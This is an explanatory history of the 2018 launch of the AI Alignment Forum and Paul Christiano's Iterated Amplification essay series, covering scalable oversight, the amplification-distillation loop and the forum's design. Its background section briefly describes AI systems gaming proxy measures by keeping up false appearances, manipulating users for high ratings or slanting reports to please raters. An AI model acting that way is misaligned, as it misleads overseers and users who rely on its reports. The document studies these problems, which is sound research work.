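# The launch of the AI Alignment Forum and its Iterated Amplification sequence, 2018

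## Background: supervising capable AI, and the idea of iterated amplification

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss how to build artificial intelligence systems that try to do what people want. The team behind LessWrong, an older public forum about reasoning, opened it on 29 October 2018. Three series of essays launched with the site. One, "Iterated Amplification", contained essays by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, who had been publishing on the subject since 2014, mostly on a personal blog. Christiano selected and ordered the essays and added a preface, and the Forum released the series between November 2018 and February 2019.

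Christiano uses "AI alignment" to mean getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants, though other writers use the term more broadly. By his definition, an assistant that misreads a medical scan while trying to help is aligned but incompetent. An assistant that reads scans very well but slants its reports to please the hospital that rates it is not aligned, and it becomes more dangerous as its skills improve.

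### The limit of human judgement

Developers train a machine-learning system by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever scores well, and researchers call the score a training signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), an announcement from the week before the Forum opened, sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For some tasks, a program can supply it, by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. Most useful tasks allow no such check, so a person supplies the signal by doing the task for the system to copy or by judging the system's attempts. But some tasks are too complicated for any one person to do or judge. OpenAI's examples are designing a transit system and managing every detail of a large computer network's security.

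*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the technical paper behind the announcement, adds economic policy and scientific research to the list. Waiting to see whether the economy grows gives one answer about a policy after several years, and a system that learns from thousands of trials cannot learn much at that pace. Developers often pick a substitute that they can measure now and that usually goes along with what they want, such as the paper's example of user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. When a system optimizes the substitute hard enough, the substitute stops tracking the real goal. The system may keep up false appearances or manipulate its users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

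A person can train a system by judging its output only while they can tell good output from bad. Past that point, the scores keep rising, but the person is now rewarding output for looking good to them, and the scores alone may not show the change.

The problem that Christiano and colleagues described in 2018 has become more pressing now that AI systems are far more capable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies it to the plan of having AI agents do alignment research themselves. The paper argues that training on human feedback optimises machine-written research to appear correct to human judges, whose approval is weak evidence of correctness on tasks with no clear standard of success. The mistakes that survive such training will tend to be ones that people overlook, so a later round of human review is unlikely to catch them. Reviewers also catch less when they are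 under pressure to get through a large volume of machine-written work. The paper does not count errors, and it claims only that reviewed AI research *could* contain more of them than comparable human research.

### A loop of two steps

Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for producing a training signal that unaided human judgement cannot provide. The signal comes from an overseer that judges the AI's behaviour. At first, the overseer is a person.

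The proposal alternates between two steps. In *amplification*, the overseer can give pieces of a hard question to many copies of the current AI assistant. Together they are slow and use a lot of resources, but they can answer or judge more than the overseer could alone. In *distillation*, developers train a single fast assistant to reproduce what the slow group does. The new assistant then replaces the old one, and the two steps repeat with copies of it.

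Suppose that Maria has to decide whether an old house is worth its asking price. She cannot tell by looking at it, but she can split the question into parts: what similar houses nearby sold for, how long the roof will last, and what the repairs would cost. She gives each part to a different assistant, none of them very good, and uses their replies to reach a verdict, which takes her a day. After she has done this for several hundred houses, a new assistant studies the questions and her verdicts until it can reach much the same verdict in a minute, without splitting the question up. Maria then staffs her office with copies of this better assistant. She can now take on questions that were too hard for her before, such as which of twenty streets a housing association should buy in, because she can hand out the valuation of a single house as one small part of the work.

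Nobody in this story tells the assistants what a house is really worth. The standard for a good verdict is contained in how Maria divides the question and weighs the replies. Christiano and colleagues stress this feature most. They compare their method with the one behind AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess. In AlphaZero, a slow search through possible moves improves on what a fast network can do, and the network then learns from the improved version. The rules of chess determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no such outside score, so the assistant has to learn the goal from the human's way of working while learning the skill.

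The loop starts slowly because an untrained assistant returns nonsense. At first the person answers only the questions they can handle without help, and the assistant learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the assistant's easy answers to answer slightly harder questions, which the assistant learns in turn. At each stage the person with helpers is only "modestly smarter" than the assistant alone, but if all goes well, these gains accumulate until the last assistant approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of the original person. Training discards the questions and sub-questions, so the assistant may reach its answers differently from the way such a team would.

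OpenAI states two assumptions that iterated amplification depends on. The first is that a person given part of a task can identify smaller parts of it. For example, someone defending a network could divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest parts unaided, such as telling whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. It is far from obvious that the work people most want from advanced AI can be divided this way.

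Those assumptions concern competence, but alignment requires another. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a guest post on Christiano's blog, gave the scheme its common abbreviation, IDA. It describes the hope that an AI built this way stays aligned with its user's interests while performing as well as the best systems of its day. That requires both steps to preserve the overseer's purpose. The assistants have to serve it as a group, and the copy has to inherit it along with the answers. A fault from an early round carries into later ones, because the assistants of one round make up most of the overseer in the next.

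The experimental support in October 2018 was limited, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. They had tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a small network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The assistant learned almost as quickly as a system trained directly on the right answers. This was evidence that the training loop can be stable, but the researchers acknowledged that it didn't show whether people can break up the tasks that matter. The case for iterated amplification therefore rested mostly on argument, most of it in Christiano's essays.

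*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still lists amplification among the proposed approaches to scalable oversight, the current name for the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. It also lists debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such protocols in production.

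### Paul Christiano

Christiano came to the subject from theoretical computer science. According to Daniel Filan's introduction to an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano received a doctorate in 2017 in learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data. He then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on language models. He so wrote the oldest essays in the series as a graduate student and the newest as a researcher at OpenAI.

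In 2021 Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and in 2024 he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will favour. Crediting him with the invention is generous, since the 2018 paper cites work on learning from human feedback from as far back as 2009, but he was certainly among the people who made the method practical. The method is closely connected to amplification, because it works only as far as people can judge the outputs, and the essays are about what to do beyond that point.

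Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes an attempt to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and to use them to detect and correct misalignment, which is a different line of research from amplification. Christiano still worries about supervision, writing that even optimists about current methods of preventing malicious behaviour typically expect those methods to fail at some point, when people can no longer recognise such behaviour even after someone points it out. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

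### LessWrong, sequences and karma

The Forum inherited its software, staff and many of its habits from LessWrong. In *A brief history of LessWrong*, Ruben Bloom (2019) traces that site to Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing in 2006 about how to hold more accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved to LessWrong, a new community site, in 2009. Activity there fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared the site dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017 and relaunched it on new code, and LessWrong had full-time developers instead of volunteers for the first time.

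Yudkowsky had seeded LessWrong with a long run of almost daily posts, which readers came to know as "the Sequences". Many of the posts depended on earlier ones, and readers grouped and recommended them as courses of reading. When an edited book of the posts appeared, Yudkowsky called their poor organisation the fourth-largest mistake of the project and regretted not having made them easier to read in order. The word *sequence* also came to mean any set of LessWrong posts under one title in a fixed order. The rebuilt site made sequences a feature of its software, so that a reader who finishes one post finds a link to the next.

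A blog or a forum works against that kind of reading. LessWrong's front page ranks posts by a formula that mixes their age with their *karma*, the score that a post gains or loses as registered users vote on it, and so even a much-admired essay sinks from view within days or weeks. Users have karma too, the sum of what their posts and comments have earned, and the votes of users with more karma count for more. A post's score is therefore usually higher than the number of people who voted for it. Karma is a fair sign of approval among the people who vote. It is a poor measure of readership, because most readers of a public website never vote at all. (The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score of its own.)

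Most of Christiano's essays were already free online before the Forum existed. Putting them in order on a new site might have helped more people find them, and might have helped people who had read one or two see them as parts of a single research programme. Votes, comments and citations give some evidence of whether more people found the essays. It is harder to tell whether readers came to see a single programme, since that is largely a matter of what they understood. The timing makes both effects harder to isolate, because OpenAI's announcement, the opening of the Forum and the start of the series all fell within about a month of one another. A reader who discovered iterated amplification that winter could have done so through any of the three.

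## Where the amplification essays were before the Forum, 2014 to mid-2018

Before the Forum opened, the main place to read about iterated amplification was Christiano's blog on the publishing platform Medium, which he first called "AI control" and later "AI Alignment". The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, supported the early essays with a grant. Arbital, an online encyclopedia project, held copies of many of them. Christiano's index page there, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 titles without grouping them, describing the essays, or suggesting which to read first.

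Christiano's index also stops early. In the copy on the Alignment Forum's wiki, his last edit is dated 2 February 2016. None of the 41 titles contains the word "amplification" or "distillation", so a reader who searched for amplification by name would have missed the idea behind the loop, although it was already in the essays. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an AI that takes whichever action its overseer, an imaginary human called Hugh, would rate highest after considering it at length. He suggests starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and making both more capable in parallel, for instance by having the agent advise Hugh on his ratings. This proposal is recognisably an ancestor of amplification.

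### One essay and its copies

Christiano wrote "The Steering Problem" in 2014. It asks whether someone who could use human-level abilities, but not look inside them, could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. The full text, which survives in a copy on Arbital, is long and has four parts that introduce the problem, define it, answer objections, and survey possible approaches.

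The version of *The steering problem* on the Agent Foundations Forum, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran, is a short notice that links to the full document. In it, Christiano apologises for "the proliferation of nomenclature". He says the problem seems less hard to him than when he began thinking about it explicitly, and that he now suspects it is a smaller share of AI safety than he first thought.

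A third version appeared on LessWrong in *Recent AI safety work*, a round-up that Christiano cross-posted from Ordinary Ideas, another of his blogs. He gives the essay one paragraph. There he is "much more optimistic" about solving versions of the problem soon, but he takes this mostly as a sign that the problem leaves out the hardest parts of AI safety.

He then wrote a status report, *The state of the steering problem*, which rates his candidate solutions by the kind of AI available. He thinks he has a reasonable solution for a system that answers precise questions as well as a human, though it is hard to test. His solution for a very powerful predictor is promising but unsatisfying. His solution for systems that learn from rewards or from labelled examples, the closest of these to what researchers were building, is "superficially plausible", and he has little idea whether it would work.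 He doesn't describe any of the three solutions, so readers had to know the other essays to judge the ratings.

Readers therefore got different impressions of the steering problem depending on which page they had found. The long document defined the problem in full but made it seem more central than Christiano now thought it was, while the LessWrong round-up gave his latest opinion without defining the problem. In November 2018 the Forum carried an abridged version of *The Steering Problem*, with a closing note in which Christiano wrote that later posts had superseded most of the original. The unabridged text is still easy to find because another copy is now in the Forum's wiki.

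### What made the essays hard to enter

A blog presents essays by date, which suited people who had followed Christiano since 2014 and could relate each new essay to earlier ones. It didn't suit newcomers, because the essays depend on one another. In *Approval directed agents*, for example, Christiano refers readers to two other pieces for a precise definition of "approval upon reflection". He compares one of his designs with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, without explaining what AIXI is. He mentions a danger that is worse for his "proposed implementation of indirect normativity", which he describes elsewhere. He also leaves his three biggest concerns for follow-up research, including whether anyone could build such an agent without giving it internal goals of its own.

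The terminology also kept changing. "AI control" became "AI alignment", but Christiano published his essay explaining what he meant by alignment only on 7 April 2018, more than three years into the project. He grouped approval-directed agents with two other designs as "act-based agents", a label he meant to use only until someone suggested a better one. He later used "amplification" for much of what he had called "bootstrapping", and went on to distinguish capability, reliability and security amplification. One explicit version of the scheme was called ALBA before Ajeya Cotra's summary popularised the abbreviation IDA.

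Some terms changed meaning over time. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", originally meant an idealised tree of people. A person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. By mid-2018 Christiano was using HCH for a stronger arrangement in which the copies can also talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory. According to Alex Zhu, who wrote a guide to the research that year, most readers still took HCH in the older sense. They could therefore misunderstand essays that used the newer one.

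*Iterated amplification*, a page on a reader's wiki, gives some idea of how much terminology readers faced. It has 28 entries for terms that Christiano often uses, and several entries contain two or three terms. Not all of them are specific to amplification, and some may date from after 2018.

Ben Pace, a member of the team that built the Forum, described the effect in comments under the Forum's version of *The Steering Problem*. After reading one of Christiano's posts, Pace would clearly understand some detail but not the bigger picture that made it interesting. Pace added that many people had long been very confused about what motivated the research. Pace had a stake in the remedy, so this account needs other support, and some comes from Zhu, who had no part in building the Forum. Zhu wrote the guide after being very confused, finding that others were confused in similar ways, and going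 back to Christiano many times to clear things up.

### Why the existing sites did not help

The nearest thing to a research forum where confused readers could ask questions was the Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened to outside contributors in March 2015. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) dedicates the site to technical discussion of the problems in MIRI's own research agenda and similar problems. Many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory, according to the forum's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!* The topics it lists for the forum include how an agent should decide when other agents can predict its choice, and how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The post also lists topics to exclude, starting with general advances in AI and machine learning, unless someone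 applied them directly to one of the forum's topics.

The organisers explained the narrow scope in *New forum for MIRI research*, their announcement on LessWrong. They said that academics they sent to LessWrong had wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory. The exclusion of machine learning annoyed some readers at once. One called the result an ivory tower and complained that there was no place at all to discuss practical AI safety. A researcher who worked with MIRI replied that the exclusion was not so strict, and that a post on why deep learning could or could not learn human values would be welcome, but one on how well deep learning performs at standard tasks would not.

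By that rule Christiano's essays were admissible, and he did post there, but they were an awkward fit. Much of the forum's work began with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power, and put off the question of how to build them. Christiano increasingly began with existing learning methods and asked how to make them safe. In *My recent posts*, he gives the forum a round-up of a month's essays from Medium, including one arguing that researchers should first consider the case in which AI arrives without any surprises about how it works. He then asks whether it would be better to link to each essay as he writes it. Either way, the essays would be on a different site from the researchers.

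Newcomers had a harder time. The administrators planned to let anyone with a Facebook account submit a link to work published elsewhere, but the public would see it only after two members had "liked" it. Newcomers had to link to several good pieces of their own before they were invited to write posts. These rules kept the standard high, but they didn't help a reader who wanted to ask what a word in Christiano's essays meant. The LessWrong team, which replaced the site in 2018, judged that the old site's design made it hard to bring in new researchers. The team was promoting its own alternative at the time, but the rules support its judgment.

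Some of the best discussion of Christiano's work took place in the blog's comment section. Wei Dai in particular questioned Christiano there, and later summarisers relied on those exchanges. However, comments on a personal blog mainly reach its existing readers, and Christiano had no group of colleagues there to answer questions when he did not. LessWrong would have been the natural alternative, but it was nearly deserted in 2015 and 2016.

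People who followed the field closely already knew of Christiano's programme before anyone curated it, but they lacked a reliable account of how its parts fitted together. In one LessWrong discussion of what MIRI might do differently, a commenter could think of only one other approach that was "somewhat developed", and it was Christiano's.

### Readers write their own summaries

In the first half of 2018 several readers tried to provide one. Cotra's summary was the best known. William Saunders followed with an account for people who had already read Cotra's. Recent posts and discussions had changed Saunders's understanding of the scheme, and Saunders warned that anyone who had not read "the right posts/comments" could easily miss the change.

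The change concerned the overseer, on whose judgement the whole scheme depends. Saunders found that the essays suggested two different kinds of overseer. One is a helpful person who gets a request in ordinary language and has between fifteen minutes and a day to handle it, delegating parts as needed. The other may look only at tiny pieces of information from a fixed, limited set. This restriction is meant to keep out inputs that could mislead or corrupt the overseer, such as a persuasive but false argument. Christiano had guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders calculated that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these are roughly the numbers of possible two-word and seven-word phrases.

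An overseer of the second kind receives only a limited set of inputs, so one could in principle write down the person's response to each and use the list instead of the person. Saunders understood Christiano to think that this version was the most likely to work. Readers who found the first kind of overseer plausible, and then counted Christiano's optimism as a further reason to believe in it, would be combining evidence about two different proposals. Saunders had pieced this together from blog posts and comment threads, and cautioned that the reading could be mistaken.

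Zhu's "Paul's research agenda FAQ" appeared on LessWrong on 1 July 2018. It is the fullest of these early accounts, with about thirty numbered questions on what the research aims to do, how the system is supposed to stay aligned, whether it would be useful, and how far along the work is. Most answers end with references to the relevant essays, about twenty in all. Zhu wrote the FAQ to clear up common misunderstandings, so the questions also show what readers had been getting wrong. For an introduction, Zhu sent beginners to Cotra.

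Many readers thought that the AI had to learn human values in full. Zhu answers that it learns to act in ways its overseer would approve of in the short term, as if someone were rating each action from 1 to 5. It doesn't need to know much about people to know that they would object to being killed. Zhu also calls it a common misconception that the loop of amplification and distillation is the whole scheme. Imitation mainly gets each new assistant started. Further training is supposed to provide most of the assurance that the assistant stays aligned. In that training, the stronger, amplified overseer rewards the assistant, questions it about its reasons, and occasionally audits an answer in depth.

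Another correction concerned people who mistook Christiano's optimism about his research agenda for a belief that he had solved alignment. Zhu wrote that the agenda was "not very close" to completion. It depended on solving problems that were open across machine learning, such as understanding what goes on inside a neural network.

Christiano found serious errors in earlier drafts of this guide and asked Zhu to correct them. In the published version, Zhu admits to still being confused about how the trained system relates to HCH, a question close to the centre of the proposal.

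LessWrong's *Research Agendas* listing shows 126 points and 74 comments for the FAQ, including votes and comments from later years. The site's moderators also chose it for the curated section. Many of the comments are requests for clarification, some from readers who had read a summary or two and still did not understand the outline. One could not tell HCH from the amplification step. Another asked whether a trained assistant was supposed to consult its overseer while working and, if so, whether this was the main safeguard or a backup. A third thought Cotra's summary required, from the first round, a training method good enough to copy a whole human mind, and wondered whether it was the wrong post.

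One reader later wrote that the FAQ helped them understand the agenda as a whole for the first time, rather than in "individual bits and pieces", and that this was a major reason they eventually came to work on it. This is only one person's recollection, but it matters for judging the Forum's series, because some of the gain in coherence came before the series existed and from people other than Christiano.

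The longest exchange under Zhu's FAQ began when Yudkowsky asked how far Christiano endorsed it, before putting much effort into arguing with it. The post now carries a note that Christiano has no major disagreements with it. Yudkowsky and Christiano went on to argue at length, and Christiano said that one part of Yudkowsky's criticism rested on a misreading of the proposal. One reader could not easily tell whether they were getting anywhere, since most of the progress seemed to come from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations one after another, and asked why they did not spend a weekend talking in person instead. Another reader answered that a private meeting might well be more efficient, but nobody else would learn from it.

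## Building and opening the Alignment Forum, July to October 2018

On 10 July 2018 the LessWrong team announced the beta of a new site for alignment researchers. The team had spent several months discussing with the people behind the Agent Foundations Forum whether to rebuild that forum on LessWrong's code. They found the old site hard to maintain and thought its subject had become too narrow. Agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical study of idealised agents, was one of several approaches to alignment, and the team wanted people with other approaches to be in touch with MIRI's researchers and with one another. Christiano's essays, which had never quite suited the old forum, clearly fit this wider scope.

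Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock built the site. They thanked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps research groups working on catastrophic risks, and EA Grants, a funding scheme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, for the support that made it possible. They also thanked Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Eric Rogstad.

### The trial

The beta was closed at first. A few administrators invited researchers and gave them permission to post and comment, while everyone else could only read. The team called it a "fairly major experiment" and wanted to fix bugs and find out whether researchers liked the approach. To avoid opening an empty site, they copied some suitable posts from LessWrong and asked a few people to write new ones.

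So many posts appeared on the first day that one reader asked whether this was the normal volume. It was unusually high because participants in MIRI's summer programme for young researchers had spent the day writing up ideas they had been thinking about. A similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts, and nobody had expected so many. Several readers complained that they could not digest them all at once, and one pointed out that each post would have received more discussion if the organisers had spread them out.

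Other complaints were about mathematical notation. One researcher relied on LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas, and found that copied equations stayed linked, so editing one silently changed the other. This made the researcher "doubt [their] sanity for a moment". Many users of the old forum wrote in a separate editor and hoped to reuse their posts in papers, so text without its formulas was no use to them. By the launch, the team had added a second way of writing posts that let people paste in text with its formulas intact.

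The Forum's wider scope took longer to show in its posts. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018), published on launch day, lists six recent posts from the new forum. Five are about how idealised agents should reason or make decisions, with titles such as "In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games". The sixth proposes a way to measure an AI's impact on its surroundings, so that its designers can discourage side effects. The list probably exaggerates how much of the site was still agent foundations, because MIRI picked posts that interested its own readers. But the Forum would need work from researchers at other organisations if they were to treat it as theirs.

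### The case for a forum

On 29 October the team declared the site open. In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*, published that day, Habryka, Pace and colleagues wrote that their first priority was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI. They argued that the field needed to coordinate many researchers who worked at different organisations and had very different approaches. Twenty years earlier they might have founded a journal or a conference, but they preferred a website because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The team's 2021 revision, *Welcome & FAQ!*, lists the advantages: authors can publish immediately, readers rate quality by voting, and anyone can share a post by sending a link.

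A forum is faster than a journal, but its review is not necessarily "more comprehensive". A journal editor gets at least one or two people to read a paper closely and takes responsibility for the decision. On a forum nobody has to read anything, voters give no reasons, and a post without comments has had no review. But comments are public, so later readers can follow an objection and the reply to it, whereas journals have usually kept their referees' reports private. The comparison with a journal hardly mattered for Christiano, because he was publishing informal arguments about systems that nobody had yet built, and his realistic alternative was his blog. He could already publish there immediately, but the blog lacked a group of researchers who would respond.

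*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an analysis of the alignment literature, argues that the emphasis on exchanging information quickly has made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. Readers of Christiano's essays had the same difficulty before 2018. A fast forum could easily have made it worse, so the team also planned introductory material.

Habryka and colleagues argued that alignment researchers needed another website because none of the existing ones had been set up for discussion among the 50 to 100 people working in the field. OpenAI had a blog, DeepMind's safety team had just started one, and Christiano had his own. The Agent Foundations Forum and LessWrong both allowed discussion, but it was unclear what a writer there could treat as common knowledge. An author who didn't know whether readers had heard of HCH, for example, had to explain it every time or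 lose some of them.

The new site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum. Habryka wrote in a guest post on MIRI's blog, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, that the team would shut down the old forum over the following weeks. With MIRI's help, they imported everything on it and redirected the old web addresses so existing links would still work. Habryka wrote that MIRI had built and maintained the old forum "for the past two years", but it had been open to the public since March 2015. The import included some of Christiano's earlier work, such as "Stable self-improvement as a research problem", one of the posts MIRI recommended when it opened the old forum.

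### Who could write, and where

The Forum opened with between 50 and 100 members, and the team expected to add others "rarely and slowly". Members came mainly from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, or worked with people there. The team was looking for a moderator at each of MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI who could invite new members, reasoning that these people knew the researchers better than website developers did. It had not confirmed any moderators by the launch. Regular contributors to LessWrong and full-time researchers in neighbouring fields could also apply through a short form.

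Only members could post or comment on the Forum directly. Everyone else took part through LessWrong, and the two sites shared their user accounts.

Suppose Amina, a programmer with no connection to any of these organisations, wants to respond to a member's new post. She can log in to the Forum with her LessWrong account, but the words "not a member" appear in the corner of the screen and she cannot comment. But the software has automatically copied the post to LessWrong, so she comments there to point out that the argument uses "overseer" in two senses. Her comment appears immediately. LessWrong users vote for it and she gains LessWrong karma, but people reading the post on the Forum don't see it.

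Then a member who also reads LessWrong finds the comment useful and promotes it. It now appears on the Forum as well, under Amina's name, and she can reply directly to members who answer her. When members vote for it, both the comment and Amina gain Forum karma. On LessWrong the comment has two scores, a main one that combines votes from both sites and a smaller one from the Forum alone. Readers on the Forum see only the Forum score.

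The promotion also lets Amina vote on other people's posts and comments on the Forum, and her votes change their Forum scores. She still cannot post there directly. If members keep promoting her contributions and give them significant karma, the software recommends her to the moderators, who decide whether to invite her to become a member.

In July the team planned to let only administrators promote comments, but by October any member could. Outsiders could take part much more easily than on the Agent Foundations Forum, where their links stayed hidden until members approved them. Amina's comment is public from the start, and she needs a member's help only to reach the researchers.

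However, she does need a member to notice her. During the trial, someone asked whether Forum authors would be notified of replies on LessWrong or would mostly ignore them. The team had not decided, but reported that people posting on the Forum wanted the LessWrong comments to be easier to find. Members could also have trouble getting their own comments onto the Forum. One member, who used GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong, had to remember to go back to each comment and move it to the Forum by hand.

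### Experts and newcomers

The team wanted the Forum to serve established researchers and bring new people into the field. These aims conflict, because specialists want to skip the basics and beginners need someone to explain them. Habryka describes this as a balance most scientific fields have to strike. Specialists need to talk to others who share their background, but new ideas spread through public discussion, where potential researchers can also prove themselves.

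In July the team had argued for a "semi-private" forum, which the public could read but only invited people could write on. It credited much of LessWrong's value to the alignment research done there, and thought newcomers had been able to join in because the discussions were easy to find. But it believed that an open site served some of researchers' needs less well, chiefly the need for focused technical discussion. It wanted a separate karma score so that readers could see what technical researchers in particular thought of a post.

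LessWrong marked Forum scores with the Greek letter omega, and only people the moderators had approved could have one. One LessWrong user hated this "even more explicit status stratification" and wrote, "Please at least hide our lack of worth from us". The same user rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialised sections that readers could choose between. Another commenter imagined a site where everyone could invent their own karma score and filter LessWrong by any group of people they liked, with the Forum as just one such filter.

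The team had a good reason to keep a separate score: a LessWrong total mixes votes from people who can assess a technical argument with votes from people who simply enjoyed reading it. Hiding the Forum score on LessWrong would have spared some feelings, but it would also have prevented newcomers there, who probably needed the information most, from seeing which posts researchers valued. Still, the complaint was accurate, because the system did rank people and displayed the ranking beside their comments.

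The connection to LessWrong also risked putting researchers off. The other topics on that site had deterred some academics in 2015, and the new Forum copied everything researchers wrote to it. The team therefore asked everyone it had invited to the beta whether the connection would make them contribute more or less. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant that it didn't matter, the 34 people who replied gave a mean of 3.7 and a median of 3, and only one person answered below 3. If all 34 answered this question, at least 17 chose exactly 3, so the connection made no difference to half or more of them. Most of those who did care liked it. Researchers who disliked LessWrong may have been less likely to fill in the survey, however.

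### What the first users asked for

The survey also asked what people wanted to read. The respondents had to imagine seeing one post a day and say how often they would want each type of content. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 once every three or four months, 3 once every month or two, 4 once every week or two, and 5 a third of all posts. The team printed the results at the launch and again in *Welcome & FAQ!*:

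| Type of content | Mean score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical research typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning research typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and reasons for pursuing an agenda | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion of interesting topics with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
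| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasting of advanced AI | 2.2 |

With 34 respondents, the gap between 4.4 and 4.2 means very little. These users wanted machine-learning research about as much as theory, which supports the team's decision to widen the old forum's scope. They also wanted plenty of discussion about why people were pursuing particular agendas, which many readers had found missing from Christiano's essays.

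Explanations of earlier work scored lower, at 3.7. Because the steps on the scale are very uneven, that score is further from the top than it looks, and corresponds to roughly one post every two or three weeks. The team planned to launch with about one post a day from its introductory series for six to eight weeks. Some of that material was new, and the survey had asked about people's usual reading rather than a launch period. Even so, the schedule suited newcomers better than the researchers who had answered the survey.

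The respondents also predicted how much they would write themselves. Their predictions added up to 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, and the team promised, with a winking emoticon, to report on everyone's accuracy in a year. By the time of *Welcome & FAQ!*, shortly before the Forum's third anniversary, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. That is nearly two posts and between eight and nine comments a day, or about twice as many posts and more than two and a half times as many comments as forecast.

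The forecast and the later totals are only loosely comparable, because the forecast covered the 34 people who answered, while the totals cover everyone whose work reached the Forum, including people whom members had promoted from LessWrong. The totals may also include older posts from the Agent Foundations Forum. They don't show how well the respondents predicted their own habits, but they do show that the site stayed active after the launch. Posts drop out of sight sooner on a busy forum, which made it more useful to keep related posts together in a series.

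### The three opening series

Habryka divides the effort to help newcomers into two parts, easier ways to join the discussion and better introductory content. For the content, the team had arranged three series with researchers at three organisations:

- *Embedded Agency*, by two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski
- *Value Learning*, which Rohin Shah of CHAI compiled and partly wrote
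- *Iterated Amplification*, which Christiano wrote and compiled

Christiano's series was part of the plan from the first day, although some stored copies of the launch FAQ list only *Embedded Agency* and *Value Learning*. Those copies still refer to three series, and Shah (2018) named all three topics a week after the launch in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, an issue of a weekly research digest.

*Embedded Agency* is about agents that are part of the world they act in. In the usual theoretical models, an agent stands outside its environment and chooses actions like a person playing a video game. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world and is smaller than the world it has to model. When it reasons about its surroundings, it may also be reasoning about itself, and Garrabrant and Demski describe the problems that follow. MIRI timed the series to coincide with the launch, and the first post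 appeared that day.

Shah's *Value Learning* series starts with the idea that an AI could work out what people want by observing what they do, and then pursue it. One of its earliest posts, which appeared on the Forum before the amplification series began, was Christiano's "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He supposes that we know exactly how a person would respond in every possible situation, and argues that working out the person's goals would still be difficult. People make mistakes, and an AI that treats all their behaviour as a perfect expression of their goals will only learn to reproduce it, including the mistakes. To do better than the person, the AI needs a correct account of which actions were mistakes.

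*Embedded Agency* also introduced readers to amplification early. One of its posts is about how an agent can build a more capable successor that keeps its goals. In Shah's summary, one hope is that the agent could create the successor by amplifying itself, much as in Christiano's scheme. The agent would then have to be able to break down any problem it met and ensure that none of the pieces led to harmful computations. OpenAI had named the need to break tasks down as one of its own assumptions. Now two MIRI researchers were discussing it in a series on another subject, on the site where Christiano's essays were about to appear. Before the Forum, a reader would have had to follow several websites to notice this connection.

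Habryka hoped the series would become "a major part of how new people get involved" in alignment research. The team invited beginners to ask questions under the posts, and asked people who already knew the ideas to give feedback on how well the posts explained them. In principle, a newcomer confused by one of Christiano's essays could get an answer from Christiano or another researcher, and later readers could see it.

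For each series, the team had chosen someone who worked on the approach. This had a clear advantage in Christiano's case, since Zhu had needed his corrections to describe the agenda accurately. But Christiano had worked on these ideas for years, and he was not necessarily the best judge of where a newcomer would get confused.

When the Forum opened, the series' 29 October page, *Iterated amplification*, contained only an outline and a note that posts would follow every two or three days.

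## Selecting, editing and ordering the essays, October 2018 to February 2019

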